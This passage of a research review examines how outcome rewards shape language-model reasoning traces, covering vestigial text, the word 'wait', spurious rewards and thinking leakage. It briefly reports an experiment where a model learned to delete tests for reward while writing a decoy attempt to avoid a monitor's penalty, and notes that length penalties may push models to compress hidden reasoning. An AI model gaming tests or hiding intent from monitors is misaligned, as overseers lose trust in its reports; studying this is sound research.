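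The post's main evidence comes from a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it wrote its reasoning first. When Arditi, at the author's request, forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

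The author attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning was vestigial. The result supports a weaker claim, that some of the decision evidently happened without written reasoning. If the rule approves half of the applications, guessing would give 50%, so the model kept between about half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The drop of 18 to 26 points could come from the format or from real dependence on the text. Brief training in the new format would help to separate these explanations.

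Arditi and colleagues' results also support the idea that training reinforces text that merely correlates with success. Across several hidden rules, they measured how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute. Training tended to increase these mentions if using the attribute had initially correlated with correct decisions, and to suppress them if it had correlated with incorrect ones. For example, under a rule that approved only applicants with *negative* net income, a base model that mentioned income would usually draw the sensible conclusion and lose the reward. Traces that left out income or focused on a master's degree earned the reward more often, although the degree was irrelevant to the rule.

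The post's account of a programming experiment at OpenAI is more speculative. The model could earn its reward by deleting the tests, but a monitor penalised it for writing that it would do so. It learned to write a long attempt at the problem and then delete the tests anyway. The author suggests that the attempt was left over from earlier in training, when the model was still trying to solve the problem. Nobody had checked this by following the traces through training. The monitor's penalty also means that the reward didn't depend only on the outcome.

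Idle text may also include some of the rechecking that R1-Zero is known for. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal behind words such as "Wait" roughly halved backtracking in several model families without changing their accuracy.

### A trace that shrank to a placeholder

Reasoning traces can also disappear even when the prompt asks for them. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read several candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and give a final answer. The prompt told the model to evaluate each candidate and put its reasoning in tags. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.05.

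Responses quickly became shorter in all three model sizes. Often the only text left between the tags was the prompt's placeholder, "reasoning process here". Qi and colleagues also trained a version whose prompt asked for an answer without thinking. The table gives average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks for models trained on GSM8K alone.

| Model size | 5 candidates: thinking requested | 5 candidates: no thinking | 10 candidates: thinking requested | 10 candidates: no thinking |
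|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 1.5B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
| 3B | 55.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

The differences are mostly small on average, but some individual results differ more, in both directions. With five candidates on MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% with the thinking prompt and 63.2% without it, while the smallest model scored 58.6% with it and 62.4% without. The requested thinking is often just a placeholder, so these differences may reflect variation between training runs more than any benefit from reasoning.

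The model's traces shrank because it could do without its own reasoning. The candidates in its prompt already contained worked solutions, and it mostly had to choose among them. A 3-billion-parameter version trained on both GSM8K and MATH got 79.2% of the MATH problems right, and nearly all of those answers were copies of a candidate's answer.

That still doesn't explain why the text disappeared instead of persisting as a habit with no effect. GRPO favors short correct answers, and the models were often right on these training problems, so this bias could have removed the text. The base models' early attempts at evaluation could also have led them away from good candidates. Qi and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

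Readable reasoning returned when the models were first fine-tuned on worked comparisons of the candidates and then trained with the same reward, with a reported 1–2% loss in accuracy. The reasoning may have helped when copying became harder. With the last tenth of every candidate solution removed, the model without the initial fine-tuning averaged 34.5%, and the one with it averaged 47.1%. The fine-tuning examples could have taught other skills, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

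### Charging for tokens

Developers can discourage idle text by subtracting a small amount for every token. Suppose a plan adds $\ell$ tokens and each token costs $c$. The gradient for planning becomes

$$q(1-q)(p_1-p_0-c\,\ell).$$

If success earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, a 500-token plan reduces the reward by 0.05, so it becomes more common only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A plan that doesn't affect the chance of success becomes rarer, though it could persist indefinitely without the penalty.

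The calculation is risky because it uses the plan's current benefit. A model that plans badly may gain only two points from planning, and the penalty would then remove the plans before the model had learned to write better ones. This fits the findings of *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) on length penalties in training. Shortening the traces too quickly cut off lines of reasoning before the model had adjusted, and accuracy fell. Traces collapsed when the training problems were very easy, as expected if reasoning adds little on such problems. The paper's method applies the penalty to only some of the groups in each batch, and accuracy was hard to maintain when that share was too large.

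A length penalty could also make the remaining text harder to read. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* agrees that a penalty would probably remove useless text, but warns that it would also encourage the model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. The post reports no experiment testing this prediction.

### Mixed languages and odd words

An outcome reward does nothing to keep a trace readable, even without a length penalty. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to its base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The reward could even reinforce the mixing when it appears in a successful rollout.

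*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1's developers added a reward for keeping to one language in its reasoning traces. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that encouraging consistent language lowered performance, but doesn't say by how much. The loss can't be worked out from R1's final score of 79.8% on AIME 2024, which is slightly higher than R1-Zero's, because R1 had also gone through fine-tuning and further stages of training.

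A drop in performance wouldn't show that mixing languages helps a model reason. The model might find some steps easier in one language, but an extra reward can also lower accuracy by training the model toward a second goal.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has produced strange reasoning text, including repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". How much of this comes from outcome rewards is unclear. Examples from before the model's safety training seem to contain fewer such repetitions, so later training on the reasoning text may have caused many of them, but unusual terminology also appeared before that stage. These are individual examples, not measured rates. A word that looks meaningless to a reader could also still affect the model's next steps.

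### Intermediate states that never became steps

The effect of the reward is hard to separate from that of pretraining in ordinary traces, because the model has already learned what its words mean. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied models whose intermediate steps have no such meaning at the start. Between the question and the answer, these models produced lists of numbers, called latent states, instead of words, and took them as input for the next step.

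The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an enlarged version of GSM8K. A model trained on written steps reached 43.1% accuracy, and one that answered directly reached 18.7%. Two versions with latent states, trained only to give the right answer, reached 9.8% and 18.3%. The extra states allowed more sequential computation, but training on the answer alone did not teach the model to use it.

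Chen and colleagues found that the training signal was concentrated on the first latent state and much weaker for the later ones. During training, the states also drifted away from the region that represented the written steps. To measure what the states contained, the researchers froze each model and trained a decoder to recover the written steps from its latent states. The decoder did poorly on the models trained only on answers.

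Supervising the steps improved accuracy. It rose to 31.2% when the researchers replaced written steps with latent states one stage at a time and trained the model to predict the remaining steps. It rose to as much as 39.1% when they also required each latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct its written step.

This experiment used a supervised loss on the answer, which gave later states a weak signal. That weakness doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The experiment still shows that a training signal based only on the answer can leave intermediate steps without recoverable meaning, even when meaningful steps would make the answer more accurate. This is less likely in models that reason in words, because their tokens already have meanings from pretraining on human text.

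## Where the forms of reasoning come from

The planning gradient contains the factor $q(1-q)$, so an outcome reward can't strengthen text that a model never writes. Reward training could still build up behaviour such as rechecking from almost nothing, or it could reinforce a habit that the model had already learned from its training data. Most of the evidence on the words and formats that researchers have traced favours the second possibility, but there is much less evidence on plans and comments.

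### The "aha moment" before the reward

DeepSeek-AI described R1-Zero's rechecking as developing during reward training. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model that R1-Zero started from, on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template. They searched the responses for signs of self-reflection, using keywords and a second language model, and found that the base model already reflected on its work fairly often. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. Just before that, it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, which looks like an imitation of informal web writing.

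R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, so training increased reflection. But Liu and colleagues found that reflection didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes another team's replication in which the model learned complex self-correction without writing phrases like "Wait, wait".

These findings count against the idea that rechecking first appeared during reward training, but they don't show how the base model acquired it. To find out, researchers need models whose developers have released checkpoints from successive stages of training.

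### Tracing one word through training

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used such copies to find out where the word "wait" comes from. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and measured how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

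They then compared 18 zero-RL runs with their nine base models, which came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. None of the base models used "wait" above that rate. Training raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. In the researchers' own runs from Qwen2.5-Math, other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take its place. The table shows some of the results, including some for models trained in other ways.

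| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | Below 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | Below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | Below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
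| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The accuracy gains probably overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 16.9% in this study, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same model by giving it the question without a template. Sampling settings also differed, but some of the gain must have come from learning to answer in the required format. This doesn't weaken the finding about the word, because training still raised accuracy without the word.

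The count also depends on which runs qualify. Kou and colleagues left out released models whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to reproducing. They added this rule after seeing some poor results, and without it the count would be 22 of 23 runs.

The clearest evidence of when the word became common comes from OLMo-3, because its developers released copies of the model from each stage of training. During pretraining, the rate stayed around 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens. It jumped to 4.03 in mid-training, when the model was trained to predict more text from selected data that included reasoning traces. The rate was about 5 in the final base model. The developers then trained that model directly with outcome rewards, a method they call RL-Zero, and the rate rose to 12.68.

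Human annotators examined 27 uses of "wait" from after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective, so the hundredfold rise in the word doesn't imply an equal rise in rechecking. Mid-training also changed many things at once, so the comparison shows when use of the word rose but not which documents caused the rise.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a similar effect. Kou and colleagues examined 14 such fine-tuned models whose base models did not use the word, and 13 of them used it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to use "but" and "perhaps" instead. This fits the idea that a model picks up whichever words are in its training traces.

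### The General-Reasoner exception

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, was the only zero-RL run that acquired the word "wait." The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Most of these uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text in its pretraining data. They couldn't tell whether that text included reasoning traces. The model trained with the same recipe from the larger Qwen3-14B-Base was just under the threshold, at 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens.

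Another experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base supports this suspicion. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the model with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The average number of "wait"s per response rose from 0.3 to 5.7, or from roughly 0.09 to 0.88 per 1,000 tokens given the average response lengths. The problems were harder and the prompt was different, but under these conditions the base model was above Kou and colleagues' threshold before any reward training.

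Even at a rate below the threshold, "wait" can appear often enough for a reward to reinforce it. At 0.02 uses per 1,000 tokens, a model that writes 3,000-token responses uses the word about once every 17 responses, close to the 5% in the earlier planning example. A low starting rate therefore can't by itself explain why most of the other runs didn't pick up the word. In those runs, "wait" may not have made a right answer more likely.

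### Rewards can multiply the word or remove it

Reward training doesn't always amplify a word that the base model already uses. The developers' recipes multiplied the frequency of "wait" in OLMo-3 and MiMo-7B. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The frequency of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its initial value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step of the developers' run. The study doesn't identify which difference between the recipes caused the opposite results.

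In a more direct test, the researchers took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word "Wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with the word. The model then wrote "Wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about three million tokens. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over those steps.

About half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the length limit and received no reward, so training might have reduced the word's use by discouraging long responses. But when the limit was raised from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, the word's rate among responses that finished still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01. One possible reason is that the model had copied the word from a few hundred examples without learning to make useful checks after it.

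When a model keeps using "Wait" during training, the way it writes the word can change. During OLMo-3's RL-Zero training, the share of uses written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem that the model solved at three stages of training, it used the word 10, then 16, then 36 times, in solutions of similar length. The last solution includes "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which only restates a value that was already correct, so some of the increase looks like filler.

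### Does "wait" still signal an error?

If training adds so many unnecessary "wait"s, the word might stop being a sign of errors. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether it wrote "wait", or another word that often introduces a correction, within the next two sentences.

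The test gives two rates. The hit rate, HR, is how often the word appears after an error, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is how often it appears when there was none. Signal detection theory combines them into

$$d'=z(\mathrm{HR})-z(\mathrm{FA}),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(\mathrm{HR})+z(\mathrm{FA})],$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means that the model writes it more readily in both cases. The results for "wait" alone, before and after OLMo-3's RL-Zero training, were:

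| Model | After an error | After correct steps | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The trained model wrote "Wait" more often than the base model after both errors and correct steps, but the increase was larger after errors. The word was 2.4 times as likely after an error as after a correct step in the base model, and 2.9 times as likely in the trained one. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors. The wider set of correction words showed the same pattern, with $d'$ rising from 0.57 to 1.09.

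This is the study's best evidence that reward training improved some aspect of rechecking, even though the word came from earlier data. But the test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted, and it doesn't measure whether the model then corrected them. The improvement was also specific to this kind of training run. When OLMo-3's developers applied rewards after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, $d'$ rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell slightly in the 32-billion-parameter one.

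### What one word can't show about planning

"Wait" usually introduces a correction, so its frequency is weak evidence about planning. A plan may start with "first", take the form of a numbered list, or appear in a comment, and planning may improve without any change in how often such words appear. The 17 runs could therefore have produced new ways of planning that the count would not detect. The models in those runs also had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero, and were trained on mathematics in English.

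One problem with counting behaviours instead of words is that the choice of judge can reverse a trend. Kou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with a panel of human annotators on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. The panel's labels showed the share of sentences that revised something rising from 1.3% to 15.9% during reward training. One judge's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled many of the base model's sentences as revisions when the panel did not. The sample shows this reversal, but it is too small to give precise rates.

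Taveekitworachai and colleagues also relied on a language model to count plans. Their counts suggest that Qwen2.5-7B planned often before any reward training, so planning probably wasn't new in that model either. No study has followed plans through the stages of training as Kou and colleagues followed the word "wait".

### Habits that predict improvement

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at four broader habits:

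- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the goal

Subgoal setting is the form of reasoning closest to planning. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training on the game, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

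Before the reward training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before the reward training. After fine-tuning on examples of backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen. After fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, its accuracy stayed at about 30–35%, so longer responses alone evidently didn't help.

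The researchers also tried examples that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers, and Llama did just as well after these as after the correct ones. This makes sense if the examples only have to supply a way of searching, since the reward can then select the searches that succeed. The quality of the examples may still matter, because a failed Countdown attempt can contain correct arithmetic and sensible guesses, and trying many combinations suits this game unusually well.

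When Llama had learned all four habits, reward training strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the two planning habits, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Both persisted if the examples Llama had learned from paired each of them only with backtracking. An outcome reward therefore doesn't favour planning in general, and whether a planning habit persists can depend on the model's other habits.

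Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify the habits, so their frequencies may suffer from the same problem as the judge in Kou and colleagues' study. The accuracy results don't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Counts of written checks can also mislead. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The count would have fallen even though the model was still searching.

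Because the examples came from the same game as the test, the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical text. They selected documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, to increase the share showing these habits, and continued Llama's pretraining on them. When Llama was then trained with the reward, it improved as much as Qwen. This strongly supports the view that the habits come from pretraining, at least for small models and this game.

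### Using a habit at the right point

If the base model already has these habits, training could help by changing when it uses them. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 10.0% on the 120 AIME problems, with their reward-trained version, which scored 19.3%. They then ran both models on the same text as it was generated, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

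These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent is about 250 borrowed tokens in each. Finding those tokens required running the trained model at every step.

Few of the borrowed tokens looked like reflection. In successful responses to problems that the base model never solved in 16 attempts, about three-quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Pause words such as "Wait", the opening word "Alright" and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6%. Although "Alright" was rare, forcing the base model to start with it was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%.

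Zhang and colleagues found that forcing the base model to write "Wait" reduced its accuracy. When they inserted the word each time the model wrote a section heading straight after a formula, a place where the base and trained models often differed, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they instead inserted it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens, accuracy was 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word almost six times per response on average.

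These experiments suggest that the benefit depends on where the word appears and what follows it. They don't show whether training created new ways of solving problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% at least once and the trained model 61.4%, so training hadn't increased the number of problems the model could solve in that many attempts. But the combination of the two solved 67.5%, which suggests that the trained model's choices can lead the base model to solutions that neither finds as easily alone.

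### Python that never runs

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied a form closer to the comments in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's programs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers mathematics questions by writing a Python program and predicting its output, although it cannot run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.8166…, and correctly concluded that the answer was $3\sqrt{13}$.

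Before reward training, the model did this in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses. The table compares it with three other models.

| Model | Responses with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Python use under correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Rises sharply, then falls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Falls |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Falls |
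| OLMo2-7B | 0% | n/a | n/a | Little change |

(The paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, but only 28.0% is consistent with its overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

Correct rewards moved each model toward the form of reasoning that worked better for it, as the planning gradient predicts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more Python because Python helped, then less as its reasoning in prose improved. After 150 steps it used Python on 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar fall for Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, while a Llama model almost never used code before or after training.

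Shao and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, giving each response a 1 or 0 with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards, and it eventually used Python in 95.6% of its responses. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

A random reward is unrelated to success, so the planning gradient would be zero on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.05 can't go above 0.06. Over many random updates, this asymmetry could make common behaviour more common. Without clipping, the researchers no longer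 saw a consistent increase in Python, and accuracy went up or down by chance.

Other researchers dispute how much of the accuracy gain this explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen many of the test problems. In its experiments with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review also describes a third account, in which clipping has too small an effect to matter and a strong enough model from any family can gain from random rewards. It concludes that the question is still open.

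*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides some evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. One experiment used strings of random tokens as training questions and gave random rewards. The results depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. Without it, a partly trained OLMo-2 model never scored above 23%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the instruction eliciting useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

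This dispute is mainly about accuracy. The increase in Python was measured separately, and memorised test problems wouldn't by themselves explain it. The increase shows that a form of reasoning can spread even when the reward carries no information about whether that form helps.

Whether a form of reasoning helps also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math had seen many solutions with code during pretraining. They couldn't check its training data, but they found that the model stopped using code when they retold familiar problems with a different story.

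### Why reasoning might take the form of comments

In the distance problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a comment about using the distance formula, and the next line of code applied that formula. Human programmers often write this way, stating their intent in a short comment just above the code that carries it out. A model trained to predict public code therefore learns that a comment is likely at the start of a block, and that the code after it usually does what the comment describes.

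Comments could be an easier form for reasoning to take than "wait". People usually remove their false starts before they publish a solution, which may be why OLMo-3 so rarely wrote "wait" before mid-training. But they publish their comments with the code, so a base model trained on code should already write comments often enough for a reward to act on them. Comments also tend to come before the line they describe, so they can affect how the model writes it.

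The argument is plausible, but the studies of reward training covered here don't test it. Shao and colleagues counted responses containing the word "python", so a program with ten comments would count the same as a program with none. Neither they, Zhao and colleagues, nor Ren and colleagues report how often models wrote comments before and after reward training.

Outcome rewards could raise or lower that rate. They made Python less common in Qwen2.5-7B and removed "wait" from the model in which Kou and colleagues had introduced it, so comments could also become rarer if they don't help. To measure this, researchers could give the base model and the trained model the same programming tasks and count comments per 100 lines of code, separating comments above the code they describe from those below it. If a model has a think mode, some comments might be reasoning carried over from that mode,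 so the count would need to cover both think and non-think modes.

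## Reasoning that returns when thinking is switched off

Reasoning can carry over from think mode into comments or answers only if the model keeps its ability to reason when thinking is switched off. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 keep it because both modes use the same parameters and differ only by a few tokens in the prompt.

### How an empty block switches thinking off

In think mode, the prompt ends where the model's reply begins, and the model writes an opening tag, its reasoning, a closing tag and then its answer. In no-think mode, the software adds an opening tag, a blank line, a closing tag and another blank line to the end of the prompt, so the model starts writing just after a closed, empty think block.

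The developers trained the model to answer directly when thinking is switched off, so the empty thinking block makes a direct answer more likely. The block doesn't remove any ability or forbid any words, including "Wait". Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a reasoning trace is ordinary text between special markers, which software uses to separate it from the answer. Keeping rough work out of the answer is a habit the model has learned.

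Switching thinking off still has a large effect on some tasks. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested models on CRUXEval, where they predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output. Qwen models scored 34 percentage points higher on average with reasoning on than with empty think tags, though the benefit depended strongly on the model and the task. CRUXEval answers are short, which may leave the model little room to reason after the think block closes.

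### Reasoning in the answers of released models

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in no-think mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no think mode. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per answer and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 1,729. In its answers to MATH-500, Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never used them. Qwen3-8B used them 83,703 times in think mode, so turning thinking off removed more than 99% of them.

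A second language model judged that 92–100% of the no-think responses from three sizes of Qwen3 contained reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers' published prompt asks Qwen3 to reason step by step, so a worked solution would count as requested text (step 2 on the scale). The second model also judged only Qwen3 responses, so it is unclear whether it would count an ordinary model's solutions as reasoning too. Words like "wait" are better evidence, because the prompt doesn't ask Qwen3 to doubt its own work.

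Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different data to find out where the reasoning came from. The copy trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens per MATH-500 answer and used no reflection words. The copy trained on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning wrote 2,971 tokens per answer in no-think mode, with 64,622 reflection words in total, and was more accurate (77.4% compared with 53.1%). The long reasoning examples had evidently affected both modes. On AIME, however, the same copy used just one reflection word in no-think mode, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

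Sharing parameters between the modes may be part of the cause. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of the small network in every layer. On the 2024 AIME, the no-think answers from a Qwen3-4B model modified this way averaged 0.35 reflection words, compared with 6.01 for an ordinary model trained on the same examples. Accuracy was also higher, at 44.7% compared with 35.3%, so the extra reflection probably wasn't helping much, though the test has only 30 problems.

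### Rewarding a model in no-think mode

If no-think responses that contain reasoning are right more often than those that don't, GRPO should make that reasoning more common. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this by training three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems in no-think mode, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They evaluated the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses per problem.

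Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses also became longer and more reflective, and the smaller models changed in the same way.

| Measure in no-think mode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2.7k → 7.2k | 3.0k → 6.3k | 2.5k → 4.7k |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
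| Activation shift, $\alpha$ | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

The trained models were still far from their original think mode, in which responses had 16,000–18,000 tokens and about 120–130 reflection words. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in that mode was 74%.

The think win rate uses the original model as a judge. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $t$ of a response when the prompt ends with an open think block, and $b_t$ the probability it gives to the same token when the prompt ends with an empty one. For a response of $n$ tokens, the score is

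$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_t}{b_t}.$$

A response scores higher the more it resembles what the original model would write while thinking. The win rate is the probability that a response from the trained model scores higher than a no-think response from the original model.

The activation shift measures changes inside the model. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same text in both modes and called the average difference in its activations $\mathbf v$. If training changes the no-think activations by $\boldsymbol\delta$, the shift is

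$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\boldsymbol\delta,\mathbf v\rangle}{\|\mathbf v\|^2}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 means no movement toward think mode, and 1 means movement as large as the full difference between the modes. Qwen3-8B reached 0.56, but its activations also moved 0.58 times the length of $\mathbf v$ at right angles to that direction, so training did more than move the model toward think mode.

Zhu and colleagues call the return of think-mode reasoning "thinking leakage" and attribute much of the gain in accuracy to it. But all four measures could also have risen if the model had learned a new way to solve problems that happened to resemble thinking. To tell these explanations apart, they changed the models directly in three ways.

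### Exaggerating the change in the weights

Training changes a model's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$. Zhu and colleagues multiplied that change by a factor $c$ and ran the model with weights $W_0+c\,\Delta W$, without further training. If training had moved the model toward think mode, setting $c$ above 1 should move it closer.

| Factor $c$ | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Reflection words per response | Responses with a closing tag |
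|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7.7k | 15.8 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10.5k | 29.7 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14.2k | 60.0 | 19.4% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19.2k | 120.5 | 50.6% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28.4k | 464.5 | 40.6% |

The most surprising result is that the altered models wrote closing think tags in no-think mode, where the prompt has already closed the think block. They never wrote an opening tag, and the original model didn't write a closing tag in any of its 1,260 no-think responses. The tag usually came about 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in think mode, and the text after it most often began with the same phrase as final answers in think mode. The altered models were writing as if inside an open think block. The reward didn't depend on the tag, so this is good evidence that training had revived an existing pattern.

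Accuracy never exceeded the 74% of the original think mode. This fits the idea that training only revived existing abilities, but it isn't strong evidence for it. At $c=3$, 18% of responses hit the token limit before finishing, which lowered accuracy, and the researchers chose the factors using the same 90 problems. The experiment shows the direction training moved the model, but the trained model itself, at $c=1$, never closed the block.

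### Exchanging part of the activations

The next experiment tested how much the trained 8-billion-parameter model depended on this shift. At each layer, the activations for one token are a list of 4,096 numbers, which can vary in as many independent directions. The researchers picked eight directions that capture much of the difference between the two modes, using only the original model and training questions.

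The researchers then had the trained model write a response while the original model read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, they replaced only the trained model's values in the eight directions with the original model's values. They also did the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values as it wrote.

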